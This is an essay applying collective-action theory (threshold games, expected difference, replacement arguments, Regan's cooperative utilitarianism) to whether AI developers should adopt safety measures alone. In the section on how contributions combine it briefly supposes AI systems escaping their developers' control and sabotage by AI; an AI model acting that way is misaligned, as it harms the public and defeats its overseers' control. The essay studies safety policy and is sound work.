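# Whether AI developers have reason to contribute to collective safety when no single contribution is decisive

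## What it means for a contribution to AI safety not to be pivotal

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the danger from those systems depends on what all of the companies do. This makes AI safety, the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI, a collective action problem. Every developer could be better off if all of them took costly precautions than if none did, yet each has some interest in leaving them to the others. Pollution and national defence raise the same problem. In the AI industry, it has led to the argument that a company has no reason to hold back alone, because its rivals would carry on and nothing would change.

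Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that one company could pause at once, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. In February 2026 it had already rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The old version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identifies the collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries in September,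 saying that the United States cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also expects little from a halt by a single laboratory, though it treats a general halt as one responsible course. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument ignores many of the effects a lone pause might have.

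One claim is that a lone developer's restraint would make no difference. Another, which Anthropic also makes in its policy, is that it could leave the world less safe, because careful developers would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research. If the second claim is right, restraint does make a difference, but a harmful one, so the dispute is an ordinary one about consequences. The first claim is more puzzling, because every developer might be able to make it truthfully while together they bring about a result that none of them wants.

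### What developers contribute, and to what

The contributions at issue are mainly training new systems more slowly, adopting costly safeguards, sharing safety research, and supporting common rules. The safeguards listed in Anthropic's policy include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

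Economists usually define a public good as a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, finds that AI safety meets these conditions only in part. Lower risk meets both, since a company that spent nothing on preventing a catastrophe gains from its absence like everyone else. Knowledge from safety research largely meets them too, although patents and secrecy can restrict it for a time. The inputs to safety work, such as computing power, research funding and skilled people, meet neither, because one laboratory can have them only at another's expense and can keep others from using them.

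Some safety work also pays for itself. Blomquist and colleagues note that improving reliability can make a system perform better, and a developer can sell better performance. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021), a summary of a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, explains that such cases are easier because private and common interests tend to align when a supplier can limit a benefit to those who have paid. Other safety work is harder because the developer bears the cost while everyone benefits. A developer can then free ride, enjoying a public good while leaving the cost to others.

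The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025) distinguishes giving up resources to produce a good from restraining oneself to avoid a shared harm. Slowing down training is a form of restraint, unlike other contributions such as publishing research, which give up resources. A developer that slows down loses competitive position as well as money, because its rivals can use the time to overtake it.

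### Pivotal, superfluous and futile contributions

A contribution is *pivotal* if the collective outcome would have been different without it, assuming the other developers had acted the same way. A contribution that is not pivotal is *superfluous* if enough others already contribute, and *futile* if too few others contribute for it to help.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the free rider usually reasons about two cases. If the others produce the good, I get it without contributing, so my contribution is superfluous. If they do not, my contribution will not get it for me, so it is futile. Either way, I am better off keeping my money. This reasoning leaves out the case in between, where the others have done almost enough.

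Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, gives one example of superfluous contributions and one of futile contributions. The first adapts a case of Derek Parfit's in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for ten thousand thirsty men. In Nefsky's version, a reliable machine will fill the cart to the top whatever anyone pours in, so each pint is superfluous. The second imagines that climate change has passed a tipping point and maximal catastrophe will follow whatever anyone emits, so each cut in emissions is futile. Nefsky calls such cases closed because the outcome is already settled. In open cases, the outcome still depends on what people go on to do, even if no single act seems to matter. She thinks philosophers often confuse the question of why someone should act in an open case with the question of why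 someone should avoid taking part in a harm that is coming anyway.

The distinction matters for AI because a developer who says "our rivals will carry on" is treating the case as closed. It is closed only if those rivals have already decided what to do, and the developer may be quite unsure whether they have.

Another of Nefsky's examples shows a different kind of uselessness. Three walkers want to buy four-dollar granola bars for starving hikers from a machine that gives no change. One has five dollars, one has ten, and one has a quarter. The quarter never buys an extra bar, whatever the other two put in. A frontier developer's safeguard is seldom like the quarter, because a safeguard that is futile when nobody else adopts it may be pivotal when several others do.

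### Four ways in which contributions combine

Whether a contribution is pivotal depends on how separate contributions combine. The amount of a public good may be the sum of all developers' contributions, the smallest of them, or the largest. Economists had long assumed it was the sum when Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out the other two possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analyzed threshold goods, which exist only if enough people contribute.

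Under **addition**, every contribution changes the total, and the only question is whether the change is big enough to matter to anyone. Blomquist and colleagues' AI example is the joint development of standards for assessing safety, since the work is cumulative and benefits from each participant.

A coordinated pause, at least as Anthropic describes it, is a **threshold** case, in which the pause fails unless enough laboratories join and any beyond that number are unnecessary. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Scientific American's report on the proposal noted that no treaty obliges any of them to stop.

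Anthropic's policy also contains a **weakest-contributor** case. If one developer stopped to put protections in place and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose five developers have protections of strength 2, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the world's safety depends only on the lowest figure. A developer that goes from 5 to 8 does not make the world safer. Only the one at 2 can raise the level, and if two developers were at 2, neither could raise it alone. *All It Takes Is One* (2021), a working paper on experiments with both additive and weakest-contributor rules, also distinguishes the weakest-contributor rule by the fact that others cannot make up for one member's low contribution.

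When the **strongest contributor** decides the result, one success is enough. Blomquist and colleagues suggest as an example a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Once one laboratory has published the method, everyone can use it, and a second discovery adds nothing.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with simply adding contributions together, the weakest-contributor rule considerably reduces underprovision of a public good, and the strongest-contributor rule worsens it. Under the weakest-contributor rule, a developer that skimps lowers the level of safety it enjoys itself, so it cannot free-ride on others, whereas under the strongest-contributor rule every developer can wait for another to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report that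 their experiments support this. The result is only limited reassurance for AI, because under the weakest-contributor rule a low level of safety can persist as easily as a high one. If every other developer contributes at level 2, a developer gains nothing by raising its own contribution to 3.

Much of the argument about acting alone depends on which rule applies, and different dangers probably follow different rules. Someone who wants help with a weapon can look for the least protected model, so misuse fits the weakest-contributor rule fairly well. But if each developer's systems carry a small, separate chance of escaping its control and causing a disaster, those chances roughly add up, and a developer that makes its own systems safer reduces the total danger even if nobody follows. Anthropic's policy covers both weapons and sabotage by AI systems. The claim that acting alone would change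 nothing is much more plausible for weapons than for sabotage, unless a less careful company takes over the work that the careful one gave up.

### Five developers and one safeguard

A small threshold game, of the kind that Palfrey and Rosenthal studied, makes the definitions exact. Five identical developers can each adopt a safeguard at a cost of 1. If at least four adopt it, each of the five gains 3, including any that did not adopt. If fewer than four adopt it, nobody gains anything, and those who adopted have still paid. One developer's position then looks like this:

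| Others who adopt | Its payoff if it adopts | Its payoff if it refuses | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −1 | 0 | futile |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | pivotal |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | superfluous |

A developer is pivotal only when exactly three others adopt. It is then better off by 2 if it adopts, while in every other case it is better off by 1 if it refuses. A developer that doesn't know how many others will adopt therefore has to estimate how likely it is that exactly three will.

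Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no developer could do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). Nobody adopting is stable because a lone adopter would lose 1 and gain nothing. Exactly four adopting is also stable. If one of the four dropped out, the good would disappear and that developer's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. If the fifth joined, its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. No other number of adopters is stable. With one, two or three, each adopter could raise its payoff from -1 to 0 by leaving, and with five, any one of them could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by leaving. This illustrates a general result, which McBride (2003) attributes to Palfrey and Rosenthal, that when everyone knows the threshold, there is always an efficient equilibrium, but there can also be inefficient ones.

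With four adopters, the group gets 15 in benefits and gives up 4, which leaves 11. With five, it gives up 5 for the same 15, which leaves 10. With none, it gets 0. The collective optimum, the combination of choices with the best total, therefore includes one free rider, because a fifth adoption would lower the total without adding any benefit. Counting the public's gain as well would not change this, since four adopters protect the public as much as five do, but it would make the failure to reach four much more serious.

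The size of the gain also matters. If each developer gained 0.9 instead of 3, four adopters would still leave the group slightly ahead (4.5 against a cost of 4), but even a pivotal developer would lose 0.1 by adopting. With a gain of 3, a pivotal developer comes out ahead by 2. A developer might still not adopt because it is uncertain or pessimistic about the others, or because it hopes to be the fifth, which benefits without adopting.

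Here a developer does better by adopting the safeguard when three others adopt it, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, the label in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer general cooperation to general refusal. It is not obvious which description fits the real industry. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would not do this, but the choice fits a safeguard that needs all five developers, because each would be pivotal once the other four had adopted it. However, Anthropic also writes that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the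 lead, which sounds much more like the dilemma. Real developers also differ, and the same choice may look different to a leader and a laggard.

### Interest, duty and blame

The fact that a contribution is not pivotal does not establish that there is no reason to make it. People who argue about lone restraint often conflate three questions: whether contributing would serve the developer's own interest, whether morality requires it, and whether the developer deserves blame for refusing. The table covers only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly treats when free riding is in someone's self-interest as a question for game theory, and when it is wrong as a question for moral philosophy.

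The answers can differ even in this simple case. Suppose four developers adopt and the fifth refuses. Refusing serves the fifth developer's interest and also gives the highest total. The other four might still complain that it receives the same 3 as they do without giving up the 1 that each of them gave up. Whether that complaint amounts to a duty to contribute is a question of fairness that the payoffs in the table don't settle.

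Blame also depends on what the developer knew and what it did to find out. Suppose a developer refuses because it has good evidence that only two others will adopt, when in fact three do. Its adoption would have been pivotal, and everyone, including the developer, would have been better off. But its mistake was reasonable, so it is hard to blame it much. A developer has a weaker excuse if it never asked the others about their plans because it was convenient to believe they would carry on anyway.

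The hardest case is when all five refuse. Each can correctly say that its own adoption would have been futile, yet together they have forgone 11. Blomquist and colleagues have a related worry that calling AI safety a global public good may spread responsibility across everyone and so weaken the accountability of the few leading developers and states with the most power to act.

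## The argument from a small chance of making the difference

When a developer says its safeguard would change nothing, it usually means that the safeguard would probably change nothing. In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in what he called moral mathematics, Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances of large effects. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, builds on that chapter to give a general reply, that a contribution should be judged by its expected difference, the chance that it changes the outcome multiplied by the value of the change. If the change is valuable enough, a contribution that will most likely make no difference can still be worth making.

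Kagan is defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how its results compare with those of the alternatives. Collective harms seem to pose a problem for this view. If thousands of factories together make people ill, but the smoke from any one of them makes no difference to anyone's health, consequentialism seems to give no ground for condemning any of the owners. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points out that most rival moral theories also count effects on people's welfare as reasons, so the problem affects them too if individual acts have no effects.

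Kagan wants the reason to contribute to depend on what each act actually changes, or might change. He therefore rejects giving each participant an equal share of the total result. He uses an example of Parfit's in which five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If the result is shared equally, each rescuer gets credit for five lives, which would justify the fifth in joining even if he could instead have saved somebody else, who now dies. Equal shares would be mistaken in the same way for the five developers of the previous section. If all five adopt, each gets credit for 3 of the 15 units of benefit, although the fifth adoption added nothing.

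### The shop that reorders in batches

His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that the chicken's suffering is worse than the loss of pleasure from eating something else. If the butcher ordered a new chicken every time he sold one, each purchase would clearly do more harm than good. But butchers order in batches. If the butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens raised.

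A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for which 25 chickens are killed. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher reordered one at a time. If it takes *T* purchases to trigger an order of *T* chickens, the shopper has a 1/*T* chance of affecting *T* of them, so the expected effect is one chicken whatever *T* is, and the shopper doesn't need to know it.

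Kagan then corrects this first version. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on being the 25th customer. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if only 66 had come. Even the 50th customer changed nothing, because the next one would have triggered the second order. If exactly 50 people buy, each of them makes a difference, because without that person's purchase the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer. (Similarly, when exactly four developers adopt in the developers' game, all four are pivotal.) A shopper who knows nothing about the day's total should think it as likely to be a multiple of 25 as to leave any other remainder when divided by 25, so the chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25.

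Kagan accepts that the calculation depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. He imagines a shopper who learns from reliable informants that exactly 66 others will buy one that day. The expected harm of a 67th purchase is then zero, and a consequentialist has no objection to it unless it influences other people. Kagan thinks shoppers have such information so rarely that they can ignore the possibility. But a company with four competitors may constantly have similar information about what the others will do.

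### The five developers again

In the developers' game, adopting the safeguard costs 1, and each of the five gains 3 if at least four adopt. Suppose one developer thinks that each of the others will independently adopt with probability 0.5. It is pivotal if exactly three of the other four adopt. Any one of the four could be the one that stays out, so the chance is 4 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.25. Its own expected gain from adopting is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the cost, but the expected gain for all five together is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75, which is well above the cost.

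If the probability is 0.1 instead, the chance of being pivotal falls to 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0036. The expected gain for all five is then about 0.05, so a developer that adopts gives up almost twenty times as much as it can expect to achieve.

| Chance that each other developer adopts | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain to itself | Expected gain to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
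| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 4.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

At 0.5, a developer has good impartial reason to adopt, even though its adoption has a three in four chance of changing nothing. Self-interest gives it a weaker reason, because it bears the whole cost and receives only a fifth of the benefit. Self-interest favours adoption only between about 0.59 and 0.88, where the others are likely to come close to the threshold but are not sure to reach it.

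The result at 0.1 shows that the reply does not work in every case. At that value, even a developer that cares about its rivals' gains as much as its own can do better by keeping its money. The impartial case for adoption fails again near 0.99, this time because the developer's adoption is almost certainly unnecessary.

These figures count only the benefits to the five companies. If the safeguard also protects the public and each rival has a 0.1 chance of adopting it, the impartial case succeeds once the total benefit exceeds 1/0.0036, or about 278 times the cost of adopting. That is not unreasonably high for a safeguard against a catastrophe. However, the result depends on a probability nobody can estimate well. If each rival's chance of adopting is 0.05, the required benefit rises to about 2,100 times the cost.

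Expected difference can also be used to compare contributions. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that our reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefits, even if we think those reasons come from fairness or virtue, because otherwise we could not explain why it is better to help with a campaign that might succeed than to argue with hostile strangers on social media. By this measure, a developer has about seventy times as much reason to adopt when the probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.1. If it can support only one joint scheme, it should usually pick one that is close to working.

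### Buffers

Budolfson objects that people often know they are nowhere near a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so a purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the one that crosses it to have an expected effect of one shirt. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

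The unsold shirts are a buffer, which absorbs small changes in demand before they reach production. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have many of them. Wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less rather than keeping fewer. The reliability of the buffers matters more than their size. On this view, when people have evidence about how far away the threshold is, Kagan was wrong to treat 1/*T* as the chance of triggering an effect.

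A developer that puts the probability at 0.1 is in much the same position as Richard's customers, because it needs three other adopters and expects fewer than one on average. If that estimate is well founded, Budolfson's objection applies fully to the developer.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers push thresholds further apart without removing them. An act is then less likely to trigger anything, but its effect is usually larger if it does. Budolfson denies that the effect grows enough to compensate, since a rancher who gets one cent less for his cattle will not suddenly raise far fewer. Hedden answers that Budolfson considers only the short term. Lower profits one year leave ranchers less capital the next, and may drive some out of the business and discourage others from entering it.

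Hedden also thinks the T-shirt case assumes knowledge that shoppers lack. Budolfson tells us Richard's sales figures and the number that would make him print more. Shoppers may know that the chicken industry has some kind of buffer without knowing where its thresholds lie, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts know this. He adds that the expected effect need not be close to one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to outweigh the pleasure of one dinner.

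Chappell makes a related reply in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). Budolfson's argument needs demand to be stable or at least predictable, but people considering changing their behaviour for moral reasons should be unsure how many others are about to do the same.

Hedden concedes that no argument from first principles can guarantee a large expected difference, since the size of that difference depends on the evidence. That seems right, so the remaining dispute is about what a particular agent knows. Budolfson's objection is strongest when a developer has good evidence that its rivals will refuse to contribute, and much weaker when the developer has only assumed this.

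### Tiny chances and tiny differences

Nefsky doubts that expected difference can explain our reasons in collective cases at all. In a 2019 survey article, which Chappell quotes, she distinguishes acts that have a tiny chance of making a large difference from acts that could make only a tiny difference. Her objection about tiny chances draws on Budolfson. For tiny differences, she adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand torturers each turn up the current to a victim by an imperceptible amount. If there is only one victim, each torturer's expected contribution is a fraction of a barely noticeable pain. A torturer who gets a nice back massage for taking part would then seem to act acceptably, which is absurd.

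Chappell answers that the verdict depends on details the case leaves out, such as how long the pain lasts, since a slight increase lasting for decades can be a serious harm. If each massage really is worth more than the pain each torturer adds, then the massages together are worth more than the victim's suffering. The torturers' acts do make a difference, and the result is disturbing because it adds up small benefits to many people and sets them against the agony of one.

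A more basic disagreement is about whether an imperceptible change can matter at all. Kagan argues that at least one of the thousand steps must be perceptible. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain. If no step felt different from the one before, he would have to give the same answer all the way up to the thousandth switch, when he is in agony. Nefsky regards this as an instance of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and thinks an unsolved paradox can't refute her. Hedden's version avoids some of the difficulty. Two pains can differ slightly in strength without the victim being able to tell, so a step may change his pain even if he doesn't notice.

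In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) Chappell lists the mistakes that he thinks make individual acts look useless:

- rounding a tiny chance of a huge effect down to zero, the error he credits Parfit with identifying;
- claiming that a system ignores small changes although it responds to large ones, which are made up of small ones;
- generalising from the first contribution in a series to all the later ones;
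- taking the vagueness of a word, such as "healthy" for a fish population, for vagueness in the underlying facts;
- concluding that no definite number of contributions would tip the outcome because the number depends on luck.

A developer can easily make the third mistake. The fourth adoption of the five-company safeguard produces the whole benefit, but a developer might infer that adopting is useless in general because a single adopter achieves nothing. Avoiding all five mistakes still doesn't make contributing worthwhile in every case, since the developer in the calculation at 0.1 rounds nothing down to zero and still has too little to gain by contributing.

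Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, presents a dilemma that does not depend on vagueness. Ms. Lavish drives a large SUV for fun almost every Sunday, heats an indoor pool and often flies off on holiday. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, so that the two drives have equal expected value. If the chance of doing harm is too small to make Lavish's drive wrong, the expected-value approach is too weak. If the chance is large enough, Green's drive is wrong too, which Nefsky finds implausible. She thinks our obligation is to keep our emissions low enough over time, and elsewhere argues that an act can help without making a difference.

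The dilemma has less force for AI developers. Nefsky grants that a strict verdict would not be implausible if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm. A frontier company deciding whether to adopt a major safeguard may well have a chance of making the difference that is closer to 1 in 4 than to 1 in a million. A good record elsewhere would not obviously excuse it for refusing.

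### What changes when the contributors watch one another

Hedden's defence of Kagan relies on ignorance, and the simple result holds when a developer is ignorant enough to treat every number of other adopters from 0 to 4 as equally likely. Let *V*(*k*) be the total benefit when *k* developers adopt. If *k* others adopt, one more adoption adds *V*(*k*+1) − *V*(*k*). The expected addition is a fifth of the sum of the five possible additions. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving (*V*(5) − *V*(0))/5 = 15/5 = 3, which is also the average benefit per adoption when all five adopt.

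The expected difference therefore equals the average effect if the agent considers every possible number of other contributors equally likely. Other beliefs may give the same figure, but they need not. When each of the others had an independent 0.5 probability of adopting, the expected benefit was 3.75, which is above the average, because exactly three other adopters were more likely than if every number had been equally likely. When the probability was 0.1, the expected benefit was far below the average.

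Developers know something about one another because they read their rivals' safety policies, hire their staff and follow their releases. Hedden observes that as agents learn more about the thresholds and about what others will do, the expected effect of contributing will usually shrink, except in the rare case where they are exactly at a threshold. That case is less rare with only five developers. Suppose one of them starts out thinking that anywhere from zero to four of the others will adopt, with each number equally likely, and then learns the exact number. The expected benefit of its own adoption has a four in five chance of falling from 3 to 0 and a one in five chance of rising to 15.

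The group can expect to gain more if the developer first finds out whether its adoption would be pivotal. The expected gain after the cost is 3 − 1 = 2 if the developer adopts without knowing, and (15 − 1)/5 = 2.8 if it finds out first and adopts only when pivotal. A developer that cites its rivals' intentions as a reason not to act therefore has some reason to ask its rivals what they intend.

When developers watch one another, their choices also become correlated. Suppose the four others copy one another, so that either all of them adopt or none does, with equal probability. Each still adopts with probability 0.5, but there are never exactly three adopters among them, so the remaining developer's chance of being pivotal falls from 0.25 to zero. To estimate that chance, a developer needs some idea of how its rivals' decisions are connected, as well as how likely each rival is to cooperate.

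On the other hand, rivals who copy one another may also copy this developer. The definition of a pivotal contribution holds the others' choices fixed, but the expected difference should include any effect on those choices. If two others will adopt anyway and a third will adopt only if this developer goes first, its adoption raises the total from two to four and secures the safeguard. Influence can also cancel a contribution. If four others were going to adopt and one drops out when it sees this developer join, the safeguard is as secure as before, and this developer has only taken on the other's burden.

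How much developers know about each other is uncertain. Chappell's point about unpredictable consumers applies to companies that may rewrite their safety policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A published policy is some evidence of what a company will do next year, but much weaker evidence than Kagan's telephone call.

### When somebody else would do it anyway

So far the difficulty has been that one contribution may be too small to affect the outcome. The replacement argument is instead that refraining is pointless because someone else would do the same thing anyway, and it can apply even to acts with very large effects.

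Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, explains the difference with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he thinks nobody should develop. If he refuses, another scientist will take the job and do equivalent work. One person's research might be enough to produce a terrible weapon, so the act isn't small. But George's acceptance doesn't make the research any more likely to happen, because someone will do it either way.

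Appealing to expected difference therefore doesn't help in George's case. A shopper might bring the day's total up to a threshold, since the others may happen to stop just short of it. George has no such chance, because the other scientist steps in precisely when George stays out. A larger harm doesn't change this, since multiplying it by a probability of zero still gives zero.

Venkatesh thinks that competition produces many such cases. A clothing manufacturer that treated its workers better might lose its orders to one that treated them worse, and the same harm would continue. Similarly, if one firm in a carbon trading scheme buys fewer permits, others can buy them and emit the same amount. Something similar could happen with AI chips and researchers, since those that one laboratory gives up become available to its rivals.

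However, the replacement argument works only if rivals do *more* dangerous work because the company has stopped, perhaps by taking over its customers, chips or staff. If "our rivals will carry on" means only that they will continue the work they were already doing, a company whose risks add to theirs still removes its share by stopping.

The effect of a company's restraint also depends on how much of the work its rivals take over and how carefully they do it. Suppose a company gives up work carrying one unit of risk, and rivals take over a fraction *r* of that work at *m* times the risk. Total risk then falls by 1 − *rm*. If *r* is 0.8 and the rivals are equally careful, the company's restraint removes 0.2 units of risk. If their work is one and a half times as risky, it adds 0.2 units. Venkatesh expects cuts in personal emissions to be partly offset rather than cancelled, but he also notes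 that George's replacement might pursue more dangerous research, which could outweigh the chance that nobody replaces him. Complete replacement by an equally careful rival is the special case in which *r* and *m* are both 1, and a company that relies on it should have evidence for both numbers.

Timing complicates the argument further. Nefsky reports Budolfson's argument that one car trip can't cause climate harm even if it pushes emissions over a threshold, because billions of other people's emissions would have crossed it an imperceptible moment later anyway. She largely accepts this, except in the unlikely case that global emissions peak exactly at the threshold. In AI, by contrast, the nearest rival might be months behind. If a developer held back and that rival later reached the same capability, others could still use the delay to prepare.

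A common reply is that the replacement argument is self-fulfilling. Each company continues because it expects the others to, and the others reason in the same way. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* quotes a similar complaint from Nefsky, that "serious avoidable harm results" when enough people decide that their own restraint is pointless. The reply is right about the companies as a group, because although the others might replace any one company that withdrew, no company would be left to do so if they all withdrew.

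Each company may still be right about its own case. If the others have all accepted the argument and will not reconsider, what it says about its rivals is true. The same problem arises in the developers' game. Suppose all five developers are perfectly impartial, count only the benefits to one another, and put the chance of each rival's adopting at 0.1. All five refuse, which confirms their pessimism. If they had put the chance at 0.5, all five would have adopted and gained a total of 10 after costs. A group can therefore stay at the worse result even when each member calculates reasonably and nobody is selfish.

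The reply does establish that the rivals' behaviour depends partly on what they expect. A company that publicly announces that nobody will stop gives its rivals a reason to expect that, which counts against making such announcements carelessly. Whether the same point gives a company reason to stop depends on how likely its rivals are to change their minds.

### Marginal risk

The same dispute arises in AI policy over marginal risk, the added danger from one more system when others already exist. A developer might argue that a release is acceptable because it adds little to what people could already do with rivals' models.

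The objection to this standard is that the total risk can grow with the number of developers. If a rule lets each developer add one percentage point a month to the chance of a catastrophe, ten developers who all follow the rule can add about ten points a month. Each addition also becomes part of the baseline for the next assessment, so a developer's small releases could together raise the danger to a level that the rule would have forbidden in a single release.

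Marginal risk also understates the danger when several developers could cause the same catastrophe. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If any one withdrew, the chance would fall to 75%, so each adds only 12.5 percentage points. Together, these marginal risks add up to 37.5 points, leaving 50 points of the total unaccounted for. With chances of 1% each, the gap almost disappears, because the total is 2.97% and the marginal risks add up to 2.94 points. Marginal risks therefore omit more of the total as the danger grows. If the developers use such similar technology that they would all fail together or not at all, each one's marginal risk is zero.

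Marginal risk is still the right figure for a company deciding whether to withdraw alone. In the example, its withdrawal would lower the danger by 12.5 percentage points, provided nobody replaces it or follows it. But that figure should not be used to decide how much danger is acceptable overall. A government, or developers acting by agreement, can change what all three companies do, so they have the full 87.5 points to consider. If the three withdrew one after another, the first withdrawal would remove 12.5 points, the second 25 and the third 50. The first company to withdraw therefore reduces the danger least, unless it also makes the others more likely to follow.

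## Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Some arguments start from what developers should do as a group, rather than from the expected difference one developer's act would make. In the five-developer game, the collective optimum is for four companies to adopt the safeguard. If that is what they ought to do together, each of the four would seem to have some reason to do its part, however small its own effect. The difficult step in this argument is inferring what each company should do from what the group should do.

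Two situations help test that step. In the first, four other developers adopt, so a fifth adoption would be superfluous. In the second, no other developer adopts, so adopting would be futile.

### Two agents and two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines a world with two moral agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The value of the result depends on what both of them do:

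| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Each number is the value of the whole outcome, which both agents want to be as high as possible. The agents have no conflict of interest, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, because the result is then 10 rather than 0. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either, because the result is then 6 rather than 0. The same goes for Poof. So both act rightly if they both push, but they also both act rightly if neither pushes, even though the result is then 6 when it could have been 10.

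It seems obvious that both agents should push their buttons. Regan agrees, but he denies that act utilitarianism explains why, since on that theory what each agent should do depends on what the other actually does. Letting them talk doesn't solve the problem. Chappell points out in *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) that if they talked and then both perversely left the buttons alone, each would still have done the best thing available given the other's choice.

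Replacing facts with probabilities doesn't help much either. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push if *p* is above 0.375. If each agent thinks the other will push with probability 0.3, neither will push, and each will find that the other did what he expected.

The five impartial but pessimistic developers who all refused the safeguard were stuck in the same way.

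Regan turns the example into a general proof. He calls a moral theory *adaptable* if the people who follow it, however many they are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Suppose an adaptable theory requires only that people choose certain acts. If Poof does not push and Whiff alone follows the theory, Whiff must get the best result he can, so the theory must require him not to push. Because only acts count, he satisfies the theory by not pushing. The same reasoning applies to Poof when Whiff does not push. If neither pushes, both therefore satisfy the theory but get 6 instead of 10, so a theory of this kind cannot be adaptable.

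A rule that everyone should push would avoid that outcome, but if Poof is not going to push, Whiff lowers the value of the result from 6 to 0 by obeying it. Regan concludes that no theory concerned only with acts can guarantee the best results both for each person who follows it and for everyone when all follow it.

### Finding the others who will cooperate

His remedy is to make the way people decide part of what morality requires. Under what he calls cooperative utilitarianism, each agent should:

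1. be willing to join others in producing the best result;
2. work out which others are also willing and understand the situation, including who else is willing;
3. find out what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond;
4. identify the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour;
5. do their own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, they recognise each other as partners and both push. If Poof is unwilling to cooperate and won't push, Whiff is in a group of one and does best not to push, as he would under act utilitarianism.

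The second step looks circular, because Whiff is a suitable partner only if he correctly recognises Poof as one, and vice versa. Regan spends much of his book showing that the process can end after a finite number of steps. The cooperators need to know that the others will act on the plan they judge best, but they don't need to know in advance which act each will choose.

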